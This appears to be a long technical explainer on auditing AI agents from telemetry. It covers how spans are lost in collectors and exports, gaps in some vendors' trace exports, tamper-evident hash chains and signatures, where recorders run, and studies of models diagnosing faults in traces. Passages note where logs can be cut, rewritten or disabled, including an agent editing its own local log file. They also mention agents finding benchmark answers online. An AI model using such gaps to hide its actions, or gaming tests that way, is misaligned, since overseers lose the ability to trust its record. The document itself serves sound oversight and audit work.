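Mistral warns that redaction patterns can also miss free-form personal information. A customer's description of an illness, for example, has no fixed format to match. One custom rule in Mistral's documentation blanks any attribute with "email" in its name, but it would miss an email address inside the text of a prompt.

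The original text never leaves the process, so no one can recover it from the export. If developers send spans through their own OpenTelemetry setup, Mistral's redaction setting has no effect, even if it appears in their code.

### The collector

A collector can also lose data. OpenTelemetry's *Resiliency* describes the usual defaults. When the storage system is unavailable, the collector queues up to about 1,000 batches in memory and retries each for up to five minutes. It drops the oldest data when the retries run out, or new data if the queue fills first. If the collector crashes, it loses everything in memory.

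A company can have the collector write its queue to disk, which protects the data through a restart unless the disk fails or fills up. It can also put a separate message queue, such as Kafka, between two collectors. If the second collector is down, Kafka keeps the messages, but only until its retention period ends.

#### The batch processor

Since 2019, OpenTelemetry's collector has included a batch processor, which groups spans before sending them on. In November 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Deprecating the Collector Batch Processor* (2026) announced that the processor was being phased out. 雷N's Chinese-language article *告別 Batch Processor* (2026) reports that OpenTelemetry plans to remove it in May 2027.

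Part of the problem comes from one line of code in the collector's batch processor, which returns a success message as soon as it accepts the spans, before they are stored. If sending then fails, the processor writes a warning to the collector's log and drops the batch. By then, the agent has deleted its own copy because it received the success message.

Furst Morgado's *Why the OpenTelemetry Batch Processor is Going Away (Eventually)* describes a test in which the monitoring company Dash0 sent 100 traces to a collector, terminated it and restarted it. All 100 were lost when the collector used the batch processor, and none were lost when the exporter kept its queue on disk. The batch processor presumably still had all 100 in memory when the collector stopped, so a crash during light traffic would lose fewer.

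The replacement batches spans inside the exporter's queue, where a crash can still lose them unless the company also turns on disk storage. With disk storage, the collector may resend a batch if it crashed before recording that the batch had arrived. An auditor might then find `issue_refund` twice. If both copies have the same span ID, they record one refund, because separate refunds would have different span IDs.

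The batch processor also ignores the size of the spans, which matters more for agents than for ordinary web services. In one example, it sends 8,192 spans at a time, which come to 1.6 MB at 200 bytes each. But storage systems often reject messages over 4 MB, and a model span with a 10,000-token prompt takes up about 40 KB, so about a hundred such spans are enough to get a batch rejected. A company that turns on content recording to help its auditors can therefore start losing whole batches, including small spans from unrelated runs.

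#### Where the errors appear

Traces don't record that a collector's sending queue was full. Elastic, which makes search and monitoring software, lists the message "sending queue is full" among the errors that its collector writes to its own log, so an auditor who asks only for traces won't see it.

Dash0 notes that when a company sends spans to two storage systems, each has a separate queue. One system can lose spans while the other receives them all, so it's worth asking whether a second copy exists.

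### Why losses come in batches

A low average loss rate can still damage many traces. If each span has a 0.5% chance of being lost, independently of the others, the chance that all 64 spans of a run arrive is:

```text
0.995^64 = 0.726, or about 73%
```

More than a quarter of such traces would be incomplete, usually by a single span. But real losses are rarely independent, because a failed export loses every span in the batch. The same 0.5% loss rate has different effects depending on how the spans are grouped:

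| How spans are lost | 64-span traces that arrive whole | Usual damage to the others |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 73% | One missing span |
| In batches, with the whole run in one batch | 99.5% | The whole trace is missing |
| In batches, with the run spread over 20 batches | 90% | About three missing spans, close together in time |

Fewer traces are damaged when losses come in batches, but the damage is often harder to notice. A trace that has lost one span may contain orphans that reveal the loss. If the whole trace is missing, an auditor could find out only from another record, such as OpenTelemetry's counter of started spans, which includes those a sampler drops.

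Losses can also be concentrated in time. If traffic is steady, a 50-minute outage loses about 0.5% of a week's spans. The company can accurately report that 99.5% of its spans arrived, but it may have no record of what its agents did during those 50 minutes. Payments also time out during outages and overloads, and harnesses retry them. The missing runs may therefore include a disproportionate share of double refunds, so an auditor shouldn't assume that the surviving runs are typical.

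### Storage and retention

Storage systems apply their own limits to the data they receive. Anthropic warns that many shorten or drop attributes that are too long, and that a dropped span disappears from the audit trail. A company that raises the limit in its agent should also check the limit in its storage system.

Retention settings delete data by age. After the refund run is deleted, a search for it returns nothing, just as it would if the run had never happened. To tell the two cases apart, the auditor needs the current retention settings and any earlier ones, because lengthening the retention period doesn't restore data already deleted.

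Logs may also expire before traces do. Claude Code, for example, normally exports the text of the agent's replies only as log events, so the replies can disappear while the traces remain.

Retention rules can delete part of a trace before the rest. Suppose an agent requests a refund on March 1, a manager approves it on March 2, and the storage system deletes each span 30 days after it started. For about a day, only the payment span remains, as an orphan. An auditor who exports the data that day might suspect a crash or a sampling fault, even though the missing spans were deleted on schedule.

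### Downloads

An export can leave out records that are still in storage. OpenAI builds an agent's trace only after the turn ends, and it says an export includes only the traces available at the time of the request. If someone exports a session while the agent is still working, the current turn will be missing. Token counts can arrive even later, and a `null` count means the number is unknown rather than zero.

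OpenAI also delivers traces in pages. Its sample command requests up to 20 traces, one for each turn, so a session of 45 turns needs three requests. Someone who makes only the first request gets 20 traces. Each of these may be intact, and there will be no orphans to indicate that 25 more traces exist.

The response includes a `has_more` field, which is `true` when there is another page. But the sample command copies only the spans into the final file, so an auditor who receives just that file can't tell whether more pages followed.

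A search by agent can miss runs too. OpenAI's filter matches only the agent at the root of a session. If the shop searched for its checker, it would miss any session in which the support agent had started the checker as a subagent.

Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* documents a tighter time limit. Trace exports from Agentforce, the company's platform for building agents, cover only sessions that started in the 72 hours before the request. If the shop used this export and a customer complained on Friday about Monday's refund, the session could already be too old to export. The records may still be in Salesforce's data store, but the shop would have to get them another way.

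Salesforce exports one session per request and applies the requesting account's permissions. An auditor should ask which account requested the file, because another account might have received more data.

### An example: Claude's Office agents

Anthropic's agents for Excel, PowerPoint, Word and Outlook can export their traces to a company's own collector. Anthropic's documentation from December 2026 describes these exports as audit telemetry, but they omit several important parts of a conversation.

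Suppose the shop's accountant asks the Excel agent to find refunds that no manager approved. The agent reads a table of 12,000 characters, in which the row for order 4417 starts at character 9,000. By default, the export contains only the first 4,000 characters, followed by `…[truncated]`. The `tool.output_chars` attribute, listed in Anthropic's August 2026 documentation, records the full length. The auditor can calculate that 8,000 characters are missing, but can't confirm from the log that the agent saw order 4417.

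The same limit applies to prompts and tool inputs. The August list doesn't include the full length of either, so the marker shows that text is missing but not how much. Companies can set the limit anywhere from 256 to 32,000 characters, and a limit of 12,000 would have kept the whole table.

With the usual setup, the export also leaves out:

- the text of the agent's replies
- clarifying questions with answer choices, and the user's answers
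- the names of tools from outside connectors, which all appear as `mcp_tool`

If the agent asked whether to skip refunds under $500 and the accountant clicked "Yes", the log would contain neither the question nor the answer. An auditor might then blame the agent for leaving out order 4417. Companies that configure their agents through a settings document managed by an administrator, as in Claude for Government, can choose to include the replies in the log.

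The log can also contain actions that never happened. The agent records a tool's input when the tool starts, so the text of an Outlook email appears in the log even if the user never sends it.

#### Which user it was

Spans include the user's email address and account ID if the user signs in with a Claude account. Companies that use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud, Microsoft Foundry or their own gateway usually get neither. They can label each user, but only if they set this up before the run.

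Without a label, the auditor has to identify the user from other logs. In August, Anthropic suggested matching the session ID with the company's sign-in logs. In December, it said this can't work because the agent never sends that ID to the sign-in service. The auditor can instead search the gateway's or cloud provider's logs for the ID of a model request. This fails if those logs don't record the ID or if all users share one gateway credential.

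#### What changed between the two versions

The two versions also disagree about how to read other parts of the trace:

| Part of the trace | August 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval marked `manual` | The user approved the action | The agent had to ask, and the user may have refused |
| Approval marked `deferred` | The action waits for later review | The tool started without approval and may or may not ask while it runs |
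| Uploaded files | A span within the turn's trace | A separate trace, to be matched by session ID and time |
| Counts of Word edits | Included as events | Not exported |
| The export as a whole | A "complete, ordered transcript" | An ordered record of prompts and recorded tool calls |

An auditor following the August text would count a refused action as approved. According to the December text, a refusal after a `manual` decision appears on the same span, with `tool.success` set to false and the error type set to `user_rejected`.

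Some of these differences may come from changes to the software, and others from corrections to the documentation. For an older log, the auditor should use `git.sha` to identify the build that produced it, because `service.version` is always `1.0.0`.

#### When nothing arrives

A mistake in the collector's address can stop the export. If an administrator leaves out `https://`, for instance, the agent rejects the address and sends no traces or logs to the company or Anthropic. The user sees no message in the Office program, and the only warning on their computer is in the browser console, a panel for developers.

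Export can also fail when the address is valid, because the agent sends its data from the user's browser, and browsers block such requests unless the receiving server permits them. Anthropic says hosted services such as Grafana Cloud generally don't permit them, so companies should run their own collector between the agent and the service.

The agent also sends short diagnostic messages about errors, but they can't replace the traces. The agent reports only about one in a hundred errors thrown by scripts Claude wrote, so if a collector received ten such messages, there were probably about a thousand failures.

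## Checking that a log is complete and unaltered

If an export contains no traces for a given hour, the auditor can't tell from the file whether the agents were idle or the export failed. OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026) describes the same problem with dashboards. It also describes a harder case, in which every service stays up and error rates stay low while one transfer between services silently drops events.

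Regular test runs help distinguish a quiet period from an outage. Suppose the shop sends its agent a harmless test message every ten minutes. If an hour's log contains all six test runs but no customer runs, the hour was probably quiet. If the test runs are missing too, there was probably an outage. Test runs won't reveal a single span missing from a customer's trace, so detecting that requires finer checks.

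### Checks within the log

#### Sequence numbers

If a program numbers its records, a jump from 41 to 43 suggests that record 42 is missing. OpenTelemetry's spans have no sequence number, so developers have to add one. Sequence numbers can't reveal records lost from the end of the file.

Claude Code's event numbers restart with each new process. According to Anthropic, they don't restart when a user clears the conversation, even though clearing it creates a new session ID. The new session's first event might therefore be number 312, and a script that counts from 0 in every session would wrongly report 312 missing events.

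#### Expected counts

Some records include a total that the auditor can check. When a Claude Code subagent finishes, its `subagent_completed` event gives the number of tool calls it made. If that number is 12 and the export has only 11 `tool_result` events with the subagent's ID, either a result is missing or Claude Code refused one of the calls. A refusal should have produced a `tool_decision` event. The auditor can't use the token count on the same event this way, because it covers only the subagent's last request.

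Claude Code can also write complete model requests and replies to a folder, with an index that has one line for each successful reply. If the index names a file that isn't in the folder, the auditor knows which exchange to ask for.

AlSayyad and colleagues' AgentTrace writes one event when a method starts and another when it completes or fails. If the process dies in between, the unmatched start event shows that the call was under way when recording stopped. An ordinary span for the same call would never have reached the exporter.

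#### Marks for missing text

A good log marks where software cut or withheld text. In Claude Code's events, `<REDACTED>` in place of a reply means that the model wrote one but the settings kept it out of the log. The `response_length` field still gives the reply's length. If that field is 2,400 but the log has only 1,000 characters of the reply and no mark of a cut, something later in the pipeline probably cut the text.

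Claude Code gives the length of a complete request in bytes if it writes the request to a file, but in UTF-16 code units if it puts the request in the log, so the auditor has to count in the matching unit. A euro sign, for example, counts as three bytes but only one UTF-16 code unit.

#### Absent, null and zero

Suppose the shop's harness records how many people approved a refund. The three possible ways to record "nothing" have different meanings:

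| Record | Usual meaning |
|---|---|
| `{"approvals": 0}` | The harness counted approvals and found none |
| `{"approvals": null}` | The harness has the field but didn't know the number |
| `{}` | The harness didn't record approvals, or something removed the field |

Only the first is evidence that no one approved the refund. A spreadsheet may turn all three into an empty cell, so the auditor should ask for the original file.

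Real products don't always follow this pattern. These fields are from Claude Code's events:

| Field | Value | What it can mean |
|---|---|---|
| `cache_creation_5m_tokens` | 0 | The model service wrote no tokens to its five-minute cache, or didn't report the number |
| `status_code` on a failed request | Absent | The failure was not an HTTP error; for example, the connection broke |
| `agent_id` | Absent | The event came from the main agent, from a teammate agent in the same process, or from a version before 2.1.310 |

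A `tool_decision` event can also lack an `agent_id` because the company set a low limit on attributes per event. Under such a limit, the tracing library drops this field and the parent agent's ID before any others. An auditor might then attribute a subagent's action to the main agent.

### Comparison with other people's records

Checks within a log depend on the software that wrote it. Records that someone else keeps are better evidence, because the same fault is unlikely to affect both them and the log.

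#### Billing totals

An auditor can add up the tokens in the log and compare the total with the model provider's usage report. Tokens are better than dollars for this comparison because Anthropic describes Claude Code's cost figures as approximations. Suppose the log has 41.2 million input tokens for a day and the provider reports 43.9 million. About 6% of the input is missing from the log, unless the log and the usage report end the day at different hours or another program used the same account.

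Totals make outages easy to detect, but a single loss changes them too little to notice easily. For example, the checker's 900 input tokens would be about 0.002% of that day's total.

#### A gateway's request log

Many companies send all model requests through a gateway, a server that controls access and keeps its own log. If the gateway's log and the agent's log both contain request IDs, the auditor can match them. An ID found only in the gateway's log suggests that the agent's log is missing a span. An ID found only in the agent's log suggests that the request bypassed the gateway or that the gateway lost its record.

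Timeouts make the two logs harder to match, because the server may never return an ID. Claude Code can create its own ID and send it with the request, so the logs can still share an ID after a failed connection.

#### The tool owner's transactions

The most useful check on an agent that moves money is to compare its log with the payment company's list of transactions. Each refund on the list should have an `issue_refund` span with the same refund ID. The shop should give the agent its own account with the payment company, because otherwise refunds that employees made by hand will look like missing spans.

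This works less well for tools that only read. The order system may keep no record that the agent looked up order 4417.

#### The model provider's trace

A provider may have its own trace of each model request, and Claude Code's span links can identify Anthropic's trace. This trace could confirm that model call 2 took place and show which model answered, but it couldn't show that the harness ran `issue_refund`, because that happened on the shop's computers.

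### Hash chains

If someone changed a refund from $480 to $180 in the storage system, the checks within the log might not reveal it. OpenTelemetry's span format includes no signature or hash that would expose the change.

In a hash chain, each record's hash also covers the hash before it:

```text
h_i = H(h_(i-1) || r_i)
```

Here `r_i` is the text of record i, `||` joins two pieces of text, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The first record has no predecessor, so it uses a fixed starting value. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) builds a simple log this way, with the word "GENESIS" as the starting value. Three records from the refund run might look like this, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

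| Record | Content | Stored hash |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | Checker approved $480 on order 4417 | `5f3a` |
| r2 | `issue_refund`, order 4417, $480 | `c81d` |
| r3 | Reply to the customer | `07e9` |

To check the log, the auditor recomputes each hash in order and stops at the first one that differs from the stored value:

| What someone did | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|
| Changed $480 to $180 in r2 | The hash of r2 comes to `b462`, but the log has `c81d` |
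| Changed r2 and replaced its hash with `b462` | The hash of r3 comes to `3d90`, but the log has `07e9` |
| Deleted r2 | The hash of r3, computed from `5f3a`, comes to `e15c`, but the log has `07e9` |

*aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for authorizing agents' tool calls, also gives each record a sequence number. Its verification program can then distinguish a gap in the numbering from a record whose content doesn't match its hash.

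As with hashes of single arguments, the auditor needs to know the exact format of each record. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) uses a fixed binary format.

The chain also breaks if a record disappears by accident, so a mismatch is not proof of tampering. If a company samples or redacts spans in the collector, it has to build the chain afterwards, or verification will fail on every altered or missing record. Building the chain later leaves records unprotected until they are added to it.

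### What a chain misses

A chain covers only the records that enter it, so if the harness never logs the refund, the remaining records still form a valid chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not a goal of their system. The chain is also valid if a record was already false when it was logged.

A hash chain also does not reveal that someone cut records from the end. If r2 and r3 disappear, r1 still matches its hash, and the log looks like that of a run that stopped after the check. *BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on screening AI agents' genetic designs, explains that the beginning of a valid chain is always a valid chain. To detect the cut, the auditor needs to get the latest hash and the record count from another source.

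The largest gap is that anyone who controls the whole log can rewrite it. SHA-256 is public, so someone at the shop could change r2 to $180, recompute the hashes of r2 and r3 in a fraction of a second, and hand over a log that passes every check.

### Keys, signatures and outside publication

#### Secret keys

Developers can put a secret key into the hash calculation, a method called HMAC. Someone who can edit the file but lacks the key then cannot compute valid hashes. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested this method on ten-entry logs with five kinds of alteration, such as changing a field or removing a middle entry. The researchers ran 100 trials of each kind, and their program detected all 500 alterations.

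The result confirms that the program works, but it's less impressive than it looks. None of the five alterations cut entries from the end of the log, and none were made by an attacker with the key, which the shop itself would have.

#### Signatures

Another weakness of an HMAC is that the auditor needs the same secret key to check the log and could therefore forge one. With a digital signature, the shop signs the log with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed the log, but the shop could still rewrite the log and sign it again.

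*Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that adds hashes of the model's input and output to the trace while the agent runs. The platform later packages the run history, incidents and human reviews into one JSON file with its own integrity hash. Such hashes reveal accidental damage, but they help against deliberate changes only if the auditor gets them separately from the data, because whoever edits the data can compute new ones. The file's hash can't reveal changes made before the export, though the earlier hashes of the input and output might.

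#### Publishing the latest hash

The shop can regularly send the latest hash and the number of records to an outside party to stop the owner from rewriting the log unnoticed. Suppose it does this every hour, on the hour, and the refund takes place at 10:20. Until 11:00, someone at the shop could rewrite the record unnoticed. After that, a changed record or a shortened log would no longer match the hash and count that the outside party holds.

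More frequent publication shortens this window but costs more. Publication also doesn't preserve the log. If the shop deletes the records, the outside party has only a hash and a number, which show that records existed but not what they contained.

Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain sufficient for an internal audit if it is kept on storage that nobody can overwrite. If two companies have already agreed on an auditor, a timestamping service or a public register of hashes may be the cheapest option. The researchers recommend a public blockchain for disputes in which the parties haven't agreed on anyone to trust.

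#### Showing one record without the rest

An auditor may be entitled to see the record for order 4417 but not those of other customers. Bindschaedler and colleagues handle this with a Merkle tree, which combines the hashes of many records in pairs until only one, the root, remains. For four records with hashes a, b, c and d:

```text
ab = H(a || b)
cd = H(c || d)
root = H(ab || cd)
```

To prove that the third record belongs to the batch, the shop provides the record and the hashes `d` and `ab`. The auditor computes `c` from the record, then `cd`, then the root, and compares the root with the published value. In a batch of 100 records, proving that one belongs takes only seven hashes besides the record itself, or 224 bytes.

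The system also encrypts the content of each record with a separate key, so an auditor who investigates three events needs only three keys. This works only if the shop cooperates. If a court orders the shop to hand over the key for a whole batch, the recipient can open every record in it.

A hash chain can also allow content to be deleted. *aiAuthZ* computes its chain from each decision and a hash of the record's content. When the content's retention period ends, the system erases the content, keeps the hash and logs the erasure. The auditor can still verify the chain and learn what the system decided.

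### Measured costs

Bindschaedler and colleagues measured their system on artificial workloads and on recorded runs of a coding agent:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Added time per event (median) | About 48 microseconds |
| Added storage per event | 512 bytes |
| Publishing to a blockchain after every 100 events | $2.30 per 100,000 events |
| Edits, deletions, reorderings and conflicting versions of the log detected | 100%, with no false alarms |

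If each of the refund run's nine spans counted as one event, the system would add less than half a millisecond to the 8.4-second run, use 4.6 kilobytes of storage and cost about 0.02 cents in blockchain fees. The fee figure is less certain than the others because the researchers measured fees with 100 transactions on a test network.

The detection rate holds only if something remains outside the attacker's reach, such as the published hashes or an earlier copy of the log. If an attacker takes over the agent's computer, the system can protect older records but can't guarantee that new ones are true.

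*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the 512-byte figure to estimate that a million runs a day, each with a thousand records, would produce about half a terabyte daily. It adds that simple logging causes little delay compared with scanning content or checking it with a model. The paper proposes a chained record for every handover of information, including the summaries that replace an agent's older history. For each summary, the record would list the constraints kept or dropped, which could show whether an instruction such as "only refund the laptop" survived.

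### Who writes the record

The value of a hash chain depends on where the recording software runs, since the chain can't correct what the recorder misses or misreports.

| Recorder | What it can see | What it can miss | Who could change its records |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own process | Prompts, executed arguments, approvals and subagents | What a program did after the agent started it | The developer, and possibly the agent itself |
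| A gateway | Model requests and replies, and any tool calls that pass through it | Local actions, and traffic that bypasses it | The gateway's administrators |
| The operating system | Programs, files and network connections on one computer | The reason for an action, and actions on other computers | Anyone with full control of that computer |

#### The agent's process

Recording inside the agent's process gives the fullest account but is also the easiest to interfere with. AgentTrace saves records to a local file if the export fails, which protects them from a network outage. But if the agent can run shell commands under the same user account, it may be able to edit that file. Sending each record promptly to another computer reduces the risk.

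The person running the agent may also be able to turn recording off. In Claude Code, a developer's own settings can disable an export unless the company locks the setting in its managed settings. Before version 2.1.217, a developer could also redirect one type of data away from the company's collector, so an auditor of older logs should ask whether anyone did this.

#### A gateway

An agent cannot tamper with a gateway on another computer if it has no password for it. *aiAuthZ* keeps its audit chain off the agent's computer for this reason, and records every decision to allow or refuse a tool call. A gateway for model requests captures much less of what the agent does. If the agent runs a shell command, the gateway receives only the model's request for the command and whatever result the harness puts in the next prompt.

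A gateway can also change what it records. Wang and colleagues, who built an engine for evaluating agent harnesses, warn that proxies for model requests may alter the model's settings or the route a call takes. The auditor should compare the request the gateway received with the one it forwarded.

#### The operating system

On Linux, eBPF lets small programs run inside the core of the operating system and observe other software. OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0 of its eBPF tool in October. The tool captures metrics and traces from running applications without changes to their source code, so it can cover a program whose developer never added tracing.

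For the refund, such a tool might record a request to the payment service that started at 6.2 seconds and took 0.6 seconds, but it wouldn't show that the agent was following an outdated policy. AlSayyad and colleagues similarly say that methods like AgentSight, a research system that uses eBPF to match prompts with operating system events, reveal little about the agent's intentions or reasoning.

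An agent with an ordinary user account normally can't turn off an eBPF recorder, but one with administrator rights can. A company that wants independent evidence should limit the agent's rights before installing the recorder.

### The refund trace with one span missing

Suppose the auditor's file contains the text of the refund run but lacks the `issue_refund` span. The shop's harness numbers its spans in the order they end. The checks would find:

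| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Parent IDs | One root and no orphans, because `issue_refund` had no children |
| Times | No step between 6.2 and 6.8 seconds |
| Sequence numbers | Number 7 of 9 is missing |
| Tool call IDs | `call_R7` is in the reply to model call 2 and the prompt of model call 4, but on no tool span |
| Provider's usage report | No difference, because running the refund tool used no model tokens |
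| Payment company's log | Refund `rf_20931` for $480, with no matching span |

The gap in time is weak evidence of a missing span, since the harness might have been waiting for something. The sequence number shows that a span is missing but not which one. The call ID identifies it as the refund, and the result in model call 4 includes the refund ID, which a blocked call would not have returned. The payment company's log confirms that the customer received the money.

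If the shop had recorded no text, the gap in time and the missing number alone would give the auditor enough reason to ask the payment company about order 4417.

A hash chain with one record per span can help explain why the span is missing. If the shop published a count of nine records for the run and the file has eight, the record disappeared after the count was published. If the published count is eight and the chain is valid, either the span never entered the chain, or someone removed it and recomputed the hashes before the count was published.

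The payment company's record can replace much of the missing span. The $480 in that record matches the amount in model call 2, so a hook is unlikely to have changed the amount. But the checker didn't finish until 6.2 seconds, and the two companies' clocks may differ by more than a few tenths of a second, so the auditor can't use the payment company's timestamp to prove that the harness waited for the checker before it paid.

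## What experiments and investigations show about auditing from traces

Even a complete, unaltered log is useful only if someone can find the fault it records. Researchers test this by giving a reader traces of failed runs and checking whether the reader correctly identifies the fault or the step where it occurred. The reader is nearly always a language model, because a single trace can be as long as a novel.

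### Planted faults

The 25 bypassed guardrails in *When Agentic Executions Fail* were part of a larger experiment. Zhang and colleagues ran five multi-agent applications, such as an SQL assistant and a recruitment assistant. They planted ten kinds of fault, 25 times each, and added 25 fault-free runs, making 275 traces. They then removed every sign that the faults had been planted and asked five models to rank the most likely faults in each trace.

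The models read a compact version with one line per span. Each line had the span's ID, kind, name, status, duration and output size, the number of identical calls, and the first few words of the output.

The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, ranked the right fault first in 24.8% of the faulty traces. The four smaller models managed 14% to 19%, and random guessing would have scored about 9%. The models named the right component in 20% to 31% of cases, and both the right fault and the right component in 8% to 22%. Their success depended heavily on the kind of fault:

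| Planted fault | Evidence in the trace | Fault among the model's top three guesses (out of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| Tool fails | Error status | 23–25 |
| Request to another agent times out | Timeout error | 6–23 |
| Tool is about 15 seconds slow | Long duration | 0–11 |
| Agent repeats the same tool call | At least three identical calls | 2–12 |
| Task goes to the wrong agent | Unexpected recipient | 0–10 |
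| Tool output is corrupted | Wrong but plausible text | 0–5 |

The models recognized explicit errors but often missed slow and repeated calls. The duration and the number of repeats were on the line they read, so more logging would not have fixed this. A short program that looks for three identical tool calls would find every planted loop, but it could also flag harmless repeats, such as the 1,591 identical checks for new events that the agent framework made in one trace.

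Having a normal run for comparison made some faults easier to recognize. When the researchers added a fault-free trace of the same task, Qwen3-14B, one of the smaller models, improved its recognition of oversized outputs by 55 percentage points and of slow tools by 35. Recognition of corrupted outputs fell by 5 to 15 points. A shop that keeps some traces of ordinary refunds would give its auditor a similar baseline for sizes and times.

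The strongest model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, scored slightly lower on the full traces (21.6%) than on the compact ones (24.8%). The full traces had a median length of about 108,000 tokens and cost $16.45 to read, compared with $1.91 for the compact ones. On a second run at temperature zero, the model's first choice changed in 48% of cases, although its average accuracy moved by less than a point. An auditor who asks a model about one disputed run should therefore ask several times.

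### What final scores hide

Two runs can get the same score for very different reasons. Wang and colleagues, who built the evaluation engine A2E, compare two failed runs in detail, though they don't test whether a reader can find faults. In both runs, GPT-5.6 Sol had to make the Python package pyknotid work with a newer version of the NumPy library. Both timed out and scored zero.

The traces show that in the first run, which used Google's harness, the agent made six shell calls to inspect the code and changed nothing. In the second, which used the LangGraph harness, the agent patched the code, built and installed the package, and got the documented example to work. It ran out of time just before the final tests and may have needed only a few more minutes.

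A2E also scores the steps automatically, but its score for valid tool calls is misleading here. The run that repaired nothing scored 1.0 and the run that nearly finished scored 0.0, apparently because the latter's last command was malformed. An auditor should read the calls behind a score like this.

Scoring agents on how they worked as well as on their answers can also change their rankings. *TRACE* (2026) scored research agents on both. Among open-source models, DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest success rate, 65.8%, but the lowest overall score of the leading group, 0.65. AgentFounder-30B answered fewer questions correctly but had the highest overall score, 0.81.

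Kapoor and colleagues, who introduced the Holistic Agent Leaderboard in October 2025, also inspected agents' runs for shortcuts and errors. An agent that finds a test's answers online can get the same final score as one that solves the problems, and the difference appears only in the steps each agent took.

### Failures that nobody planted

#### TRAIL

TRAIL, a 2025 dataset, contains 148 traces in OpenTelemetry's format, in which experts marked the errors by hand. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) reports that 117 of them come from agents answering research questions in the GAIA benchmark. Those 117 contain 570 marked errors, about five per trace, and 270 of the errors had a high impact. The other 31 come from a coding agent working on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks.

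*Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) gives newer scores for locating these errors:

| Reader | Research traces | Coding traces |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 7.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.6% | 23.8% |
| The paper's own method | 82.3% | 86.0% |

The paper's method judges each span separately with a short prompt, so the length of the trace matters less. It got both the location and the type of error right about 62% of the time on the research traces and 64% on the coding traces. Some models could not process the longest traces. An auditor who uses a model should probably divide the file into spans first, though this could make it easier to miss an error that only shows up when two distant steps are compared.

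Models also do poorly at finding errors in other coding-agent traces without such help. In *CodeTracer* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 found about 16% of the incorrect steps, and about 17% of the steps it flagged were incorrect.

#### Who&When

Who&When, also from 2025, is a benchmark of 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The task is to identify which agent and which step caused each failure. The logs contain what each agent wrote but not the input it received. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that the original scores for identifying the right step were 25.5% and 8.8% on the benchmark's two parts. Later methods have scored higher, but researchers disagree about how much of the gain is real.

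Progress on similar tests has been modest. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a method that tracks how errors develop over long runs, identified the critical step in 34.1% of cases on average, compared with 25.7% when the same model was prompted directly.

#### Failures without a decisive step

High scores on such tests can be misleading, because a reader can sometimes do well without reading the trace. Naagarajan and Streif collected simulated customer service runs in which the agent failed without any error message. A rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time. Most of these agents had given up, and the benchmark labels the point of giving up as the decisive step.

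The researchers also used replay to search 596 failed runs for an action after which the task could no longer succeed. Only 66 runs had one, and in the other 530 the agent could still have finished the task when it stopped. For those 530 runs, an auditor will learn more by asking what the agent left undone than by asking which step caused the failure.

Mistral-24B could not separate these failures from successes. It called 99% of all runs failures, and its confidence in each verdict separated the two groups no better than chance. The number of steps in a run separated them better. Success depended on the final state of a database, and successful and failed runs could end with the same polite handover to a person. An auditor examining a refund has the same reason to check the payment company's records.

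### What each missing field costs

The most useful experiments for deciding what to log give readers the same runs with different fields removed. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, did this with 220 failed runs from three agent systems. They recorded each agent's complete input, its output and its tool logs. They also recorded metadata, which here means the task, the agents' configuration, and the system's design and code. A model that could search through these records, and that knew the correct answer to the task, scored as follows:

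| What the model could see | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

The inputs mattered more than the metadata, particularly for finding the step at fault. From outputs alone, a reader can often tell which agent made a bad decision but not whether an earlier agent had given it faulty input. Chen and colleagues also re-examined Who&When and found that in at least 21% of its cases, developers could not reliably identify the cause from outputs alone.

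In another test, the model could rerun the system from a suspected step to check its guess. That raised the step score from 30.3% to 33.3%, a much smaller gain than the inputs and metadata had brought.

Even with the full trace, the model was wrong about the step more than two-thirds of the time, but the right step is not always obvious to people either. When Chen and colleagues' experts first labeled independently, their agreement was 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the responsible agent, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. None of these studies measured how well people find planted faults.

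The refund on order 4417 shows why experts can disagree about which step was decisive. Chen and colleagues blame the point where the failure became unavoidable. If a later checker should have caught an early mistake, they blame the checker's step. By that rule, the decisive step could be model call 3, where the checker approved the refund. Another expert might choose the retrieval of the outdated policy, because the checker had no other version to compare it with, and the shop would want to fix both steps.

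#### Removing one kind of field at a time

Zhu and Pu (2026) separated the fields more finely in *TelemetrySuffBench*. They generated 312 traces, 216 of which contained a delayed fault, where an early step chose a valid reference to the wrong record. Nothing looked wrong until a later step looked up the reference and changed that record. A final check then reported the mismatch. For example, a shop's agent might choose the customer's previous order by mistake at step 3, and the refund tool might pay out on it at step 9.

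Five models had to decide whether something had gone wrong and, if so, name the step that introduced the fault. With the complete trace, they noticed nearly every fault, and they named the right step in 34% to 97% of cases. Zhu and Pu then hid one group of fields at a time on 216 of the traces:

| What the models could not see | Right step, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Nothing hidden | 40–100% |
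| The content of the decision, such as the chosen reference | 0% |
| The table of references and the retrieved documents | 9–66% |
| Parent IDs and other links between steps | 56–100% |
| Tool inputs, outputs and changes of state | 81–100% |
| The expected and actual results in the final check | 40–99% |
| Error status | 41–100% |

The zero for decision content is partly a result of the design. Zhu and Pu made the faulty traces in pairs that differed only in where the fault began. Once the decision was hidden, the traces in each pair were identical, so no reader could have done better than guess between them. Without the decision, the models nearly always picked the later step that looked up the reference as the source of the fault, because it was the earliest step that still looked suspicious.

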